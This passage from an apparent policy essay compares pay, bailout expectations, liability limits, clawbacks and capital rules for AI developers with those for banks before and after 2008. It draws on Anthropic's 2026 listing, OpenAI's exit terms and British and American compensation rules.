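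Even if a rescue were fairly likely, AI companies might still have a strong reason to avoid accidents. In the earlier example of a $10 billion accident, the backlash cost the company another $160 billion. If its owners thought there was an even chance that the government would shield them from the backlash, they would still expect the accident to cost them $90 billion on average, nine times the harm. This reasoning doesn't apply to unrecoverable harm. After human extinction there would be no government to rescue anyone, so an expected bailout can't be the reason a developer risks it.

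### Limits on liability

A law that limits what developers owe for an accident is an explicit government guarantee. The best-known precedent is the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which limited liability for a single nuclear accident to $560 million, of which the government agreed to provide up to $500 million. As Trout notes, the government charged plant owners essentially flat fees, so the owner of a dangerous plant paid no more for the protection than the owner of a safe one. Partly out of concern about charity hazard, Congress later phased out most of this government cover and made plant owners share the cost of one another's accidents.

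The law had a purpose beyond helping the industry. Insurers and plant owners had made clear that they would not go ahead without government support, and in return the owners had to buy private insurance. A liability limit can therefore give victims a more reliable source of payment than a bankrupt company, but it can also remove most of the incentive owners have to prevent a catastrophe.

A $10 billion limit on liability would protect the owners of the $800 billion developer far better than bankruptcy does. They would be risking $10 billion to earn $20 billion, so they should go ahead at any chance of catastrophe below 67%. Testing that halved a 1% risk would be worth $150 million to them, down from $4.1 billion. These figures leave out lost customers and stricter regulation, which would still hurt the owners. Expecting a rescue made the owners somewhat less careful, but a low limit on liability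 would let them treat a catastrophe that killed thousands of people as an ordinary business expense.

Some proposals for AI offer protection from lawsuits in exchange for openness. The RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis of Wyoming introduced in June 2025, would shield developers from some civil suits over harm that occurs when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use their products. Developers would have to publish technical information about their models. The bill deals with mistakes in professional work, which are usually much smaller than the disasters Price-Anderson was written for. But applying the same principle to catastrophes would be dangerous, because publishing information about a model doesn't pay for the damage it causes.

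### How to tell whether a guarantee exists

Denials and resolutions are weak evidence because they matter only if lenders believe them. Borrowing costs are better evidence, as they were for banks, because lenders who expect a rescue should charge a risky AI company less interest than an equally risky company that nobody would rescue.

The little evidence available suggests that lenders don't feel fully protected. CoreWeave, which rents out computing power and works closely with OpenAI, had $14 billion of debt and $5 billion of revenue in 2025. Ramzanali reported in March 2026 that the price of insuring CoreWeave's debt against default had been rising. Investors would have had little reason to pay more for that insurance if they had been sure of a bailout. They might still have expected a partial rescue, or expected the government to save OpenAI but let its suppliers fail.

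Measuring a partial guarantee would be hard. Suppose analysts think a company has a 6% chance of defaulting each year and that its lenders would lose half their money. Lenders who expected no rescue would charge an extra 3 percentage points of interest. If lenders charge only 2.7 points, they may think a rescue is 10% likely, or they may put the chance of default at 5.4%. AI companies are so new that nobody can confidently tell those two explanations apart.

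Researchers could instead look for sudden changes in interest rates on AI debt. If lenders took Friar's remark seriously, rates should have fallen when she made it and risen again when Altman and Sacks ruled out a bailout. Rates should have moved more for companies whose debts a federal guarantee might cover than for similar borrowers outside AI. However, private credit funds rarely publish the prices of their loans, and some AI projects borrow at low rates because a rich company such as Google guarantees their debts. Researchers who overlooked Google's guarantee could wrongly attribute those low rates to an expected federal bailout.

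Interest rates would be even weaker evidence of whether developers expect help after an accident. If a company had a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of an accident that left it unable to repay any of its debt, lenders would add only 0.1 percentage points to its interest rate, far too little to distinguish from everything else that affects its borrowing costs. Better evidence would be how much liability insurance developers buy and whether they lobby for limits on what they would owe.

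## What AI executives, staff and investors stand to gain and lose

AI companies pay their senior people mainly in shares, which expose them to more of the company's losses than a cash bonus exposes a trader to. How much more depends on how soon they can sell the shares.

### What Anthropic's founders and staff received

Anthropic had to disclose a great deal about pay when it first sold shares to the public on November 19, 2026. The sale raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026), more than the $75 billion SpaceX raised in June.

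Almost all of that money went to the company. When Anthropic (2026) announced the offering, it planned for existing stockholders to sell 23,648,646 of the shares. The seven co-founders together sold exactly that number, 3,378,378 each, according to Novaknown's *Anthropic's Founders Locked In $280 Million Each Before Trading Opened* (2026). At $83 a share, each founder received about $280 million.

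Anthropic's shares first traded at $111.50 and had fallen to $81.91 by November 24. *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation* (Bhuiyan, 2026) based its $1.3 trillion figure on the first day's closing price of $97. Novaknown values the company at about $1.5 trillion at the lower price five days later, probably because it also counts shares promised to holders of options and convertible notes. At either valuation, the owners have more to lose than in Ball's example, which valued the company at $800 billion.

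Anthropic's founders kept nearly all their shares. Dario Amodei sold about 1.4% of his, and each founder still has about 237 million shares, worth some $19 billion. Between the first trade and November 24, each lost about $7 billion on paper, 25 times the $280 million each had cashed out. The top executives of Bear Stearns and Lehman, by contrast, had taken out more money by 2008 than their holdings were worth in 2000. Even so, $280 million is enough to keep a founder's family rich for life if Anthropic goes bankrupt.

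Salaries hardly matter at this level. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing shows CEO Dario Amodei earned $18M last year*, reports that Amodei's total pay for 2025 was $18 million, mostly in stock and options. Gerut (2026), in *Anthropic’s 7 cofounders are splitting $200 billion almost evenly*, describes larger awards in 2026. Amodei and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, each got about 2.9 million restricted stock units, which are promises of shares. The units vest, meaning the company hands over the shares, every quarter for several years after the listing, as long as the Amodeis stay at the company. At the November 24 price, each sibling's units were worth about $240 million, or 1.2% of what each already owned. Even if the board made all of these units depend on safety, what the Amodeis stand to gain or lose would barely change.

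Other staff also hold large stakes. *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say* (Compton, 2026) gives a reported total of $232 billion for about 5,300 employees, an average of $44 million each, though early employees presumably hold far more than recent recruits. They could sell sooner than the founders could sell again. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Outlines Early Resale Dates as Selby Warns on AI Market* (2026), the terms let current and former staff, as well as non-founder directors and officers, sell up to 10% of their restricted shares from the first trading day. Novaknown adds that employees can sell another 35% after the company reports its 2026 results, while the founders must wait about 180 days to sell 29%.

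### Selling after the gain but before the harm

AI shares can pay out even earlier than a bank bonus, which rewards profit that the bank has already reported, even if that profit later proves illusory. A share price reflects profits that investors expect over decades. Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in its latest quarter, so people who sold shares in November were paid for profits that the company had not yet earned.

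Selling shares early matters most if a product's commercial success becomes apparent before its harm does. In the earlier example, an $800 billion developer could earn $20 billion from a release that might instead cause a $5 trillion catastrophe. Suppose the company's value rises to $820 billion immediately, but any catastrophe would come a year or two later. People who sell some of their shares in between keep the proceeds even if the catastrophe happens.

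| Who | Share of holding sold before any harm | Highest chance of catastrophe they would accept |
|---|---|---|
| Owner who sells nothing | 0% | 2.4% |
| Founder | 29% | 3.4% |
| Employee | 45% | 4.4% |
| Everyone together | n/a | 0.4% |

The table assumes that buyers don't see the danger. If they did, they would pay less, and early sellers would bear some of the expected loss. But because of limited liability, even a complete ban on selling would only lower the figure for employees to 2.4%.

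### Investors who own the victims too

Outside investors' returns have depended on when they bought. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already*, calculates that investors in the last private round, in May and June, paid the equivalent of $58.90 a share. By November 24 they were up 39%, while anyone who bought at the first public trade was down 27%.

When Anthropic listed, Amazon owned nearly 15% of it and Google about 14% (Dina, 2026, *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’*). Neither would go bankrupt just because its Anthropic shares became worthless. Both also sell Anthropic computing power, so they can benefit from its growth even if the shares do poorly.

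Index funds were due to start buying Anthropic shares at the end of November, when the index company MSCI added the company to its indexes. A pension saver with such a fund owns a little of Anthropic and a little of the banks, hospitals and manufacturers that a cyberattack might cripple. The saver should therefore want Anthropic to pay for the $10 billion of extra testing in the earlier example, which its other owners would refuse. But the fund could not force Anthropic to do the testing, because the founders control just over half of the votes on most shareholder matters.

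### How other developers pay

OpenAI filed confidentially for an IPO in June 2026, according to ABC News' *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (2026). The public can't learn from a confidential filing what executives earn. Current and former employees had already sold $6.6 billion of shares to investors without a listing in October 2025, at a price that valued the company at $500 billion.

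Google DeepMind and Meta pay their AI researchers partly in shares of large advertising companies, which the researchers can sell on the stock market soon after the shares vest. A single AI model affects the share price less than it would at Anthropic, so the researchers gain less from a successful release and lose less from a disastrous one. Reported pay can be misleading. Stanciuc notes that Sundar Pichai, who runs Google's parent company Alphabet, earned $10.9 million in 2025 by the usual measure, but $213.9 million by one that includes changes in the value of his unvested stock.

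Meta has also competed for researchers with cash. In June 2025 Sam Altman said Meta had offered some OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Meta's technology chief replied that only a few senior people had offers on that scale. Recruits receive a signing bonus before they have built anything, so it gives them no reason to take or avoid risks.

SpaceX, which owns the developer of the Grok models, has the pay plan that most clearly rewards extreme outcomes. Gerut reports that before its listing, the company granted Elon Musk two awards totaling 1.3 billion restricted shares, which could be worth up to $700 billion. Both awards require the company's market value to pass certain milestones. One also requires a human colony on Mars, and the other requires data centers in space. These awards resemble options, because Musk would lose no more on them in a total collapse than if he narrowly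 missed the targets. He would lose far more on his existing shares in a collapse, which gives him a reason to be more careful.

### Comparing shares with a bank bonus

| | Bank bonus before 2008 | Shares at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| How soon people can cash the gain | Each year, for the cash part | Founders sold 1.4% at the listing; staff could sell 10% that day |
| Whether it depends on measured safety | No; it rewarded profits or fees | The reported conditions are the listing and staying in the job |
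| Whether the company can take it back | Bear Stearns and Lehman took back nothing | People who leave lose unvested awards; money from earlier sales is much harder to recover |
| Who sets it | A board that shareholders elected | A board whose majority a separate trust can elect |

The second row is the closest match. A share price falls after a visible accident, but it doesn't measure the chance of an accident that hasn't happened. Clawback rules for listed companies don't address that risk either, because they cover pay based on faulty accounts, not harm to outsiders.

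Microsoft builds AI models and owned about 27% of OpenAI after an October 2025 restructuring. It tied some pay to security after Chinese hackers broke into government email accounts through its systems in 2023. In June 2024 its president, Brad Smith, told a House committee that a third of the individual-performance part of senior leaders' bonuses would depend on their cybersecurity work. That year the chief executive, Satya Nadella, asked for a smaller cash bonus because of the security failures, and got $5.2 million instead of $10.7 million. His total pay still rose 63%, to $79 million, because most of it was stock.

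Companies can make pay depend on security, but the amounts so far are small next to the gains from a rising share price. It is also harder to reward people for preventing rare catastrophes than for preventing security breaches. If a company paid a safety bonus after every release that caused no catastrophe, a team taking a 1% risk each time would collect it 99% of the time. It would make more sense to pay for work that outsiders can check, such as finishing tests or fixing known weaknesses, though staff might then neglect whatever the company didn't measure.

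### OpenAI's exit terms

OpenAI gave itself the power to take back equity from former employees who criticized the company. Vox reported in May 2024 that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to disparage it. Those who refused could lose vested equity, and those who signed were barred from mentioning that the agreement existed. Altman wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, and that he had not known about the provision and was embarrassed by it. Vox then published company documents with his signature that gave OpenAI this power. OpenAI removed the terms and released most former employees from their promises.

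Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, left OpenAI in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that it would behave responsibly. He refused to sign the company's non-disparagement agreement, and estimated that the equity he put at risk by refusing made up about 85% of his family's net worth.

The staff who know most about a developer's risks often have the most equity in it, and terms like OpenAI's, which threaten that equity, could keep them silent. Regulators and investors would then learn less about those risks, as they did when banks hid theirs. Even without such terms, anyone who still owns shares has a reason not to say things that would lower the price. OpenAI's terms don't show that it was taking excessive risks.

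### Executives who give their shares away or own none

Anthropic's founders have each pledged 80% of their shares to charity. If they keep the promise, each will have about $3.9 billion left at the November 24 price. *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) reports that the company's filing describes the pledges as voluntary and revocable. Lichtenberg found that Amodei had already put 4.6 million shares, about 2% of his total, into donor-advised funds, which hold money for charity. He can still vote those shares but no longer owns them.

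The pledge is good evidence that the founders want something from Anthropic besides personal wealth. But it doesn't make a risky release less attractive, because it reduces a founder's gain and loss by the same proportion, as public ownership would. A founder who wants to do as much good as possible with the money may even care more about each extra billion than a selfish founder would, because someone with $3.9 billion can already buy almost anything they want for themselves.

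Pay is a weaker explanation for any risks Altman took with OpenAI. He told a Senate committee in May 2023 that he had no equity in the company. He did have investments in companies that dealt with it, including Reddit, which signed a partnership with OpenAI in May 2024. But an executive without shares gains much less from a higher share price than Anthropic's founders do, and loses less if the company fails. If Altman did take risks, the likelier motives were ambition, competition or a belief that the technology would do more good than harm.

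### Who can overrule the profit motive

Anthropic's structure gives its directors legal permission to put other things ahead of profit. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that the company is a public benefit corporation, which must balance stockholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and a stated public purpose. Anthropic's purpose is to develop advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. The duty to balance these interests is hard to enforce, because Delaware law lets only stockholders with a large enough stake sue over it. Victims of a cyberattack could not bring such a suit unless they also owned enough shares.

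The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a stronger check. Its trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in Anthropic, and they can generally elect and remove a majority of the board. No big bank had anything like it in 2008. A board that answered to such trustees could turn down the release in the example even though the owners would profit from it.

Anthropic's trust might not have the final say, however. The founders share a special class of stock that carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters, and each founder can give away 98% of their own shares and still help decide how to use those votes. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and that it looks more like a body for good corporate governance than for AI safety. Those who can overrule it include the people with the most money at stake. They may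 also care most about safety, and outsiders can't easily tell which motive would be stronger.

In November 2023, the board of OpenAI's nonprofit, which formally controlled the company, dismissed Altman. Most of the directors held no equity. More than 700 of roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and Altman was back within five days. Staff had been expecting to sell shares at a valuation of $86 billion, and the crisis put that sale in doubt, though loyalty and fear for the company's future could also explain their threat. Whatever their reasons, directors with nothing to gain from the share price could not enforce their decision against the staff's opposition.

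OpenAI's nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, still appoints the board of the business and has owned about 26% of the business since the October 2025 restructuring. The foundation can pay for more charity when OpenAI's value rises, so it has a financial reason to approve the same releases that other shareholders want.

Anthropic also has reasons to keep growing that don't depend on who holds the votes. Mowshowitz reads the filing as showing that it has committed to about $800 billion of computing, roughly twelve years of revenue at its latest quarterly rate. Commitments it can't cancel work like a bank's debt, because Anthropic owes the same amount whether or not it goes ahead with a release. He adds that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals unless its AI can help build better AI, and that the filing mentions existential risk only briefly.

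### Staff who quit or asked for a slower pace

Kokotajlo's refusal to sign shows that a large financial stake doesn't decide everyone's behavior, but it is weaker evidence about the people who remain. If the most worried employees resign, the remaining decision-makers will on average be less worried, and the company may take more risk.

In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support international work on tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development. Many of the signers presumably owned shares that had risen because investors expected rapid progress. But a slowdown that applied to every developer would cost them much less than one at their own company alone, because rivals couldn't take their employer's customers. Mowshowitz describes a similar position at Anthropic, which will let outside evaluators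 work inside the company but won't slow down unless the rest of the industry does. Charles Prince faced the same difficulty at Citigroup in 2007, when pulling back alone would have meant losing business to rivals.

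## Whether deferred pay and clawbacks would change behavior

After the 2008 crisis, regulators tried to stop bankers from keeping bonuses for profits that later turned into losses. Similar rules for AI developers would do little if they reclaimed pay only after a disaster, because the people approving a release usually think a disaster is unlikely. Rules that reclaimed pay when someone skipped a safety test or hid the result would be more likely to work.

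### How the banking rules work

In 2009 the Financial Stability Board, an international group of financial regulators, published principles for bankers' pay, and the EU and Britain turned them into rules the next year. The EU version, as *Effectiveness and (In)Efficiencies of Compensation Regulation* (Colonnello, Koetter and Wagner, 2018) describes it, required banks to defer at least 40% of a senior banker's bonus for three years or more, and to pay at least half of the bonus in shares or something similar so that its value depended on the bank's long-term results.

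Deferring part of a banker's pay matters because the bank can cut the unpaid part if the banker's decisions turn out badly. British regulators call this reduction malus, and without it deferral only makes the banker wait. A clawback makes the banker return money the bank has already paid. Malus is much easier to carry out, since the bank just keeps the money, while a clawback may mean pursuing a former employee who has spent it.

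British rules use both deferred pay and clawbacks. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *PS21/25* (2025) cut the minimum deferral period to four years for everyone the rule covers, down from seven for senior managers. Banks must defer 40% of the first £660,000 of a bonus and 60% of anything above that. The Bank of England's *Remuneration* (2025) sets a minimum clawback period of seven years for the best-paid risk-takers, extendable to ten for senior managers. Small banks are exempt.

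The Authority, which is part of the Bank of England, had found that 70% of bad outcomes emerged within four years but less than half within three. Banks may now pay the deferred part of a bonus in yearly slices over four years, which weakens the case for four years as a reasonable compromise. On a £1 million bonus, a bank must defer £468,000 and can pay out £117,000 of it each year. After three years it has only £117,000 left to withhold, and more than half of the bad outcomes have yet to emerge. The bank could still claw back what it had paid, or cut the banker's later bonuses if the banker still worked there.

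Regulators shortened the deferral period for bonuses partly to help British banks compete for staff. Stephenson Harwood's *Bankers' Bonuses* notes that EU banks typically defer bonuses for three to five years, and that British banks could apply the shorter period even to bonuses they had already awarded. Some critics warned that the change might weaken accountability, according to Financial Reporter's *FCA and PRA halve banker bonus deferral periods*. A country that set strict pay rules for AI developers would probably face the same pressure to relax them.

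The EU also capped bankers' bonuses from 2014, at 100% of fixed pay or 200% if shareholders agreed. The cap did not limit total pay, so a bank could offer a larger bonus if it also paid a larger salary. Britain dropped its version in 2023.

### What American law covers

The main American rule is narrower. Under Rule 10D-1, which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in 2022, a listed company that corrects its accounts must recover any bonus that current or former executive officers would not have earned on the correct figures. The rule reaches back three financial years. As JD Supra's *Clawbacks and Cybersecurity* explains, executives must repay even if they had nothing to do with the error.

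A separate provision, section 956 of the 2010 Dodd-Frank Act, could have done more. It requires six agencies to ban financial institutions from offering incentive pay that encourages inappropriate risks or could lead to a large loss. According to Mayer Brown's *Some US Regulators Repropose Joint Rule on Incentive-Based Compensation* (2024), four of the agencies proposed a rule in May 2024 that would have required independent risk staff to assess the pay of senior executives and major risk-takers. But the rule could not take effect without the other two agencies, the SEC and the Federal Reserve (McGuireWoods, *(Some) Banking Agencies Repropose Dodd-Frank 956 Incentive Compensation Rules*). The FDIC, which insures bank deposits, withdrew the proposal in March 2025 (FDIC, 2025). By September 2025, fifteen years after the law passed, there was still no rule, and the SEC had moved the subject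 to its long-term agenda, according to a compensation blog's *Reg Flex Agenda* (2025).

The failure of Silicon Valley Bank in March 2023 had briefly revived interest. American Banker's *GAO* describes growing support in Congress for tougher rules on the executives of failed banks, and the Government Accountability Office urged the agencies to finish the section 956 rule. That June the Senate Banking Committee voted 21 to 2 for the RECOUP Act, which would have let the FDIC take back pay from executives responsible for a bank's failure. The bill did not become law in that Congress. It would have been triggered by the failure, so executives could have lost pay even if the bank's accounts were accurate.

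### Did the rules change anything?

The EU bonus cap is the clearest case of a pay rule that companies found a way around. *Study on Europe's top bankers* describes research by Koetter and two colleagues on 130 board members at 45 of Europe's most important financial institutions, covering three years before and three years after the EU's decision. They compared directors whose contracts broke the new limit with those whose contracts already complied. Banks cut the first group's maximum bonuses but raised their salaries, and in the 2018 draft of the study, these directors' expected total pay hardly changed.

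Suppose a banker has a salary of €1 million and a bonus of up to €3 million, and usually gets half the maximum. The bank could comply by raising the salary to €1.5 million and lowering the maximum bonus to €2 million. The banker would still expect €2.5 million a year, but would now get €1.5 million in a disastrous year instead of €1 million. Koetter compares this to insurance, and thinks it can tempt cautious bankers to take more risk.

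The evidence for that last step is weak. The draft found that risk rose at the affected banks, but the published version, *Compensation Regulation in Banking* (Colonnello, Koetter and Wagner, 2023), reports only that risk did not fall, and describes even this evidence as suggestive. The directors with very large bonuses differed from the others to begin with, so the cap may not explain what happened at their banks. Still, there is no sign that the cap achieved its purpose. An AI developer could respond to a cap in the same way, and a cap on bonuses would not affect the shares that founders already own.

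Deferral has a somewhat better record. *Regulation of Executive Compensation*, a study of the British pay code, found that British banks deferred more of their bonuses and took less risk. They also replaced their chief executives more often than American banks or other British companies did, and their pay contracts became more complicated. Banks faced other new rules in those years, including higher capital requirements, so deferral may not explain all of the fall in risk.

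The American clawback rule seems to have changed how companies keep their accounts. *After new SEC rule, companies are strengthening accounting—not executive pay* (Leeds School of Business, 2025) describes a working paper that used data from 2019 to 2024 to compare companies that first adopted clawbacks because of the rule with companies that already had them. The newly affected companies hired more accountants, paid higher audit fees and published their earnings sooner. The researchers expected boards to protect chief executives by raising their pay or tying less of it to results, but found neither.

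Companies have recovered little money through clawbacks. *Dodd-Frank Clawbacks* (Ervine 2026) cites a survey in which 118 companies had checked whether they needed to recover pay and 19 found that they did. The median recovery was $193,000 and the total was $9.8 million, about half of what Anthropic paid Dario Amodei in 2025. Cooley PubCo reports an earlier count of 205 companies that had corrected their accounts during the year. Of these, 29 said they had reviewed whether to recover pay, and two had recovered any.

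A small total doesn't prove that the rule failed, because companies that hire accountants to avoid errors will have fewer bonuses to recover, and errors often take years to surface. The accounting study suggests that companies respond to a clawback by trying to avoid whatever triggers it. The choice of trigger would therefore matter a great deal for AI.

### A clawback against a 1% risk

Rule 10D-1 applies to Anthropic now that its shares trade publicly, but a dangerous release would not trigger it unless the company also misstated its accounts. Even then, the rule would probably not cover much of the founders' new pay, because it applies only to pay that depends on financial results or the share price. The stock units that Dario and Daniela Amodei received in 2026 reportedly depend on the listing and on staying in their jobs.

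A company could write a broader policy, as many already have. Cooley PubCo (2024) cites a study by the pay consultants FW Cook in which 80% of large companies had clawback policies that went beyond the SEC's requirements. Hom, Bass-Goldberg and van Beek (2024), in *Clawback Provisions that Go Beyond SEC Requirements are Prevalent Among Large-Cap Companies*, explain that some boards gave themselves discretion to go further after well-known corporate scandals.

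Suppose an AI company promises an executive $50 million for a faster release and defers half of the payment. The release carries a 1% chance of disaster, after which the company would cancel the deferred $25 million. The executive's expected loss is 1% of $25 million, or $250,000, which leaves an expected payment of $49.75 million.

If a slower and safer release would pay the same executive $40 million, the clawback would change the decision only if the chance of disaster were above 40%. Deferring the whole $50 million would lower that threshold to 20%. These calculations leave out the executive's own shares, reputation and conscience, all of which may matter more. If 30% of disasters came to light only after the company had paid out the deferred money, as with bad outcomes at British banks, the expected clawback would fall to $0.175 million.

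The deterrent is weaker still if the executive thinks disaster is unlikely. Someone with $25 million at stake who puts the chance of disaster at one in a million expects to lose $25. Most senior bankers did not foresee the 2008 crash, so a clawback that depended on a crash would have given them little reason to act differently.

Clawbacks work better for a large company's ordinary failures, because those happen often enough for people to expect them. If the faster release had a 30% chance of causing a serious data leak, the expected clawback would be $7.5 million. The same policy might therefore make a company more careful about leaks but do almost nothing to prevent catastrophes.

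### Triggers that act before the harm

The Bank of England expects banks to consider cutting pay after a serious failure of risk management "even when this does not result in losses for the firm." An AI company could likewise cancel pay when it discovers that someone broke a safety commitment or concealed a test result.

In the example, suppose the executive can meet the faster schedule only by skipping a required safety test, and an outside audit has a 50% chance of discovering this before the company pays the deferred $25 million. The expected clawback is then $12.5 million, 50 times as much as before. This is more than the extra $10 million from the faster release, so the executive does better by running the test. The clawback would be enough if the audit had more than a 40% chance of discovering the skipped test.

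None of those figures depends on the chance of disaster. An executive who is sure the model is safe still knows whether the company ran the test, and would lose the same money for skipping it. An early trigger can therefore influence optimists, whom a clawback after a disaster would barely affect. Only a clawback with an early trigger could help prevent extinction, because nobody would be left to collect the money afterward.

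| Trigger | When the company can act | What it must establish | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected accounts (Rule 10D-1) | After it finds the error | How much the error inflated pay | Unsafe releases can have accurate accounts |
| Catastrophe | After the harm | That the release caused it | The expected penalty is tiny, and the company may be bankrupt |
| Broken safety commitment | When someone discovers the breach | What it promised and what it did | It can make vaguer promises |
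| Concealed test result | When someone discovers the result | Who knew, and whom they told | Staff can avoid running tests that might go badly |

Concealment is probably the best of these triggers, because it resembles the accounting errors that already trigger clawbacks. An investigator can compare what a company's tests found with what it told its board, its regulator or the public. If AI companies responded as listed companies did to the SEC's rule, they would hire more people to run tests and check reports. But they could also protect their executives by testing less, since a test that is never run has no result to conceal. A clawback for concealment would therefore need a list of compulsory tests, written by someone other than the company.

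Broken commitments are harder to use as grounds for clawbacks. Executives who could lose $25 million over the wording of a commitment would have a strong reason to prefer "we will take appropriate precautions" to something easier to check, such as "we will not release a model that fails this test." A regulator could set the wording, but would have to keep changing it as models improved.

Under the House resolution against rescuing AI companies, executives would give up their gains only after their companies failed. This could discourage reckless borrowing, but it would not affect a developer that skipped its safety tests and stayed profitable.

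### Who would decide

At a British bank, a committee of the board normally decides whether to cut someone's pay. It is supposed to hear from the risk, audit, legal and compliance departments, and to let the person under investigation respond. The Bank of England expects the bank to stop paying out that person's deferred awards until the investigation ends. If an AI company also paused payments, staff could not collect the rest of an award while investigators were examining a suspicious test.

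Peirce (2022), an SEC commissioner who objected to Rule 10D-1, argued that boards should have more freedom to decide whom a clawback policy covers and when recovering the money is worth the effort. Her argument is sensible for a small accounting error, where lawyers might cost nearly as much as the company recovers. It is less convincing for an unsafe release, because the owners the board represents may have profited from it too.

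Anthropic's board might be more willing than most to recover the money, since a trust with no financial interest in the company can generally elect most of the board. But companies can also abuse discretion over pay. OpenAI once had the power to cancel the equity of former employees who criticized it. If a clawback policy allowed cuts for vaguely defined "misconduct", a company could use it against an employee who told a regulator about a concealed test. A safer policy would specify exactly what triggers a clawback, exempt anyone who reported the problem, and let someone outside the company decide disputes.

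Outsiders may soon learn less about how executives are paid. On November 13, 2026, the SEC (2026) proposed that companies describe the pay of only the chief executive and the finance chief in most cases, instead of five or more executives. Companies would usually no longer have to describe the pay of a head of research or safety. Morrison Foerster's *SEC Proposes Executive and Director Compensation Disclosure Reforms* (2026) notes that the current rules still apply, and that if the SEC adopted new ones in 2027, companies would not have to follow them until their 2029 reports.

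### Dividing the blame among many teams

One team chooses the training data for an AI model, others train the model, adjust its behavior, test it and connect it to products, and an executive approves the release. If someone later uses the model to help carry out a cyberattack, each team can plausibly blame another. Some of those responsible may also have left for a competitor.

Rule 10D-1 requires every executive officer whose bonus was too high to repay the excess, so nobody has to establish who was to blame. This makes it quick and predictable, but it would not reach a researcher below executive rank who hid a bad result, and it would penalize an executive whom the researcher had deceived.

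The Bank of England expects British banks to look for the people responsible for a failure and consider cutting their pay. This includes staff who knew or should have known about a problem and did not act adequately, senior people who were indirectly responsible, and risk or audit staff whose own checks failed. Where a failure was widespread, the bank can shrink the bonus pool for a whole department or for everyone. Senior managers' duties are on record in advance, which leaves less room to argue afterward about who was responsible for what.

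An AI company could borrow the last idea most easily. Before each release, it could make one executive responsible for the decision and another for the accuracy of the test results. If the results turned out to be false, the second executive would have to show what they had done to check them. That would be simpler than reconstructing the work of several hundred people, but both executives would need the authority to stop a release.

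Collective pay cuts give colleagues a reason to watch one another, but they are riskier because they also give everyone a reason to conceal a flaw that would reduce their pay. Safety testers are especially exposed. Cutting their pay for missing a flaw would make the job less attractive, and cutting it for finding one late would discourage them from reporting it. It would be better to penalize testers only for failing to report what they knew.

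Any policy would also have to apply to people who change jobs. British rules cover "buy-outs", in which a new employer replaces the bonus someone gave up by leaving their old one. Without such a rule, an AI researcher who faced a clawback could move to a rival and receive a signing bonus large enough to offset it.

### Penalties larger than the pay

A clawback can never take back more than the company paid the executive. In the example, the faster release earns the executive an extra $10 million and has a 1% chance of disaster, so the penalty after a disaster would have to exceed $1 billion to make the slower release more attractive. If the chance were 0.1%, the penalty would have to exceed $10 billion.

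Few executives could pay that much. Even Anthropic's founders probably couldn't, since a catastrophe that bankrupted the company would make their shares worthless. Each founder would still have whatever remained of the $280 million from the listing, but a 1% chance of losing the full $280 million is an expected loss of $2.8 million, which is less than the $10 million gain. The law would also have to stop companies from insuring their executives against the penalty.

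The threat of prison doesn't depend on how much money someone has. Since 2016, a senior manager in Britain whose reckless decision causes a bank to fail can go to prison for up to seven years. A 1% chance of a seven-year sentence works out to an average of about 26 days in prison, but many people would fear it far more than a 1% chance of losing a bonus. But the crime requires the bank to fail, so the threat does little to deter a manager who thinks failure is impossible.

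Under American accounting law, prosecutors can charge executives without waiting for their company to collapse. Since 2002, the chief executive and finance chief of a listed company have had to certify its financial reports personally, and they can go to prison for knowingly certifying a false one. An AI law could similarly require a named executive to certify that the developer had run every compulsory test and reported the results accurately. An executive who lied would risk prison even if the model never hurt anyone. But the law wouldn't punish an executive whose certification was true, even if the tests were too weak to detect the danger.

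## Capital requirements, insurance and shared liability for AI developers

The owners of a large AI company have far more to lose than any executive could repay, so rules that apply to the whole company might work where clawbacks are insufficient. Banks already face such rules. Most of the proposals for AI would raise money to compensate victims, and one would require more testing beforehand.

### What capital does for a bank

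A capital requirement is a rule that a bank fund a minimum share of its assets with owners' money. The bank lends and invests this money like any other, but doesn't have to pay it back, so if its loans go bad, the owners lose before anyone else does. Capital requirements are often misunderstood. In *The Parade of the Bankers' New Clothes Continues*, the economists Admati and Hellwig (2024) rebut 44 flawed claims about banking regulation. An earlier list of 23, reprinted in Naked Capitalism's *Anat Admati the Failure of Financial Regulation* (2013), began with the mistaken claim that capital is a reserve, like a rainy-day fund.

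The bank in the earlier example had $3 billion of capital, $100 billion of assets, and a position with a 4% chance each year of losing $30 billion. That much debt was normal. Cochrane (2013) wrote in *The Bankers' New Clothes Review* that a typical bank borrows $97 to make $100 of loans. With more capital, the same position becomes less attractive to shareholders.

| Capital as a share of assets | Shareholders' expected result per year | Loss left for creditors or the state in a bad year |
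|---|---|---|
| 3% | +$0.744bn | $27bn |
| 6% | +$0.624bn | $24bn |
| 10% | +$0.464bn | $20bn |
| 20% | +$0.064bn | $10bn |
| 30% | −$0.336bn | 0 |

People have seriously proposed most of these levels. According to Law & Liberty's *Simple Banking Rules for a Complex World*, American regulators suggested 5% to 6% after the crisis, the economist Charles Calomiris 10%, and Admati and Hellwig 20% to 30%. Shareholders would expect to lose money on the position only if capital were above 21.6%, but they would prefer a safe alternative paying them $0.45 billion a year once capital passed about 10%. A capital requirement can therefore change which investment owners prefer long before it covers the whole loss.

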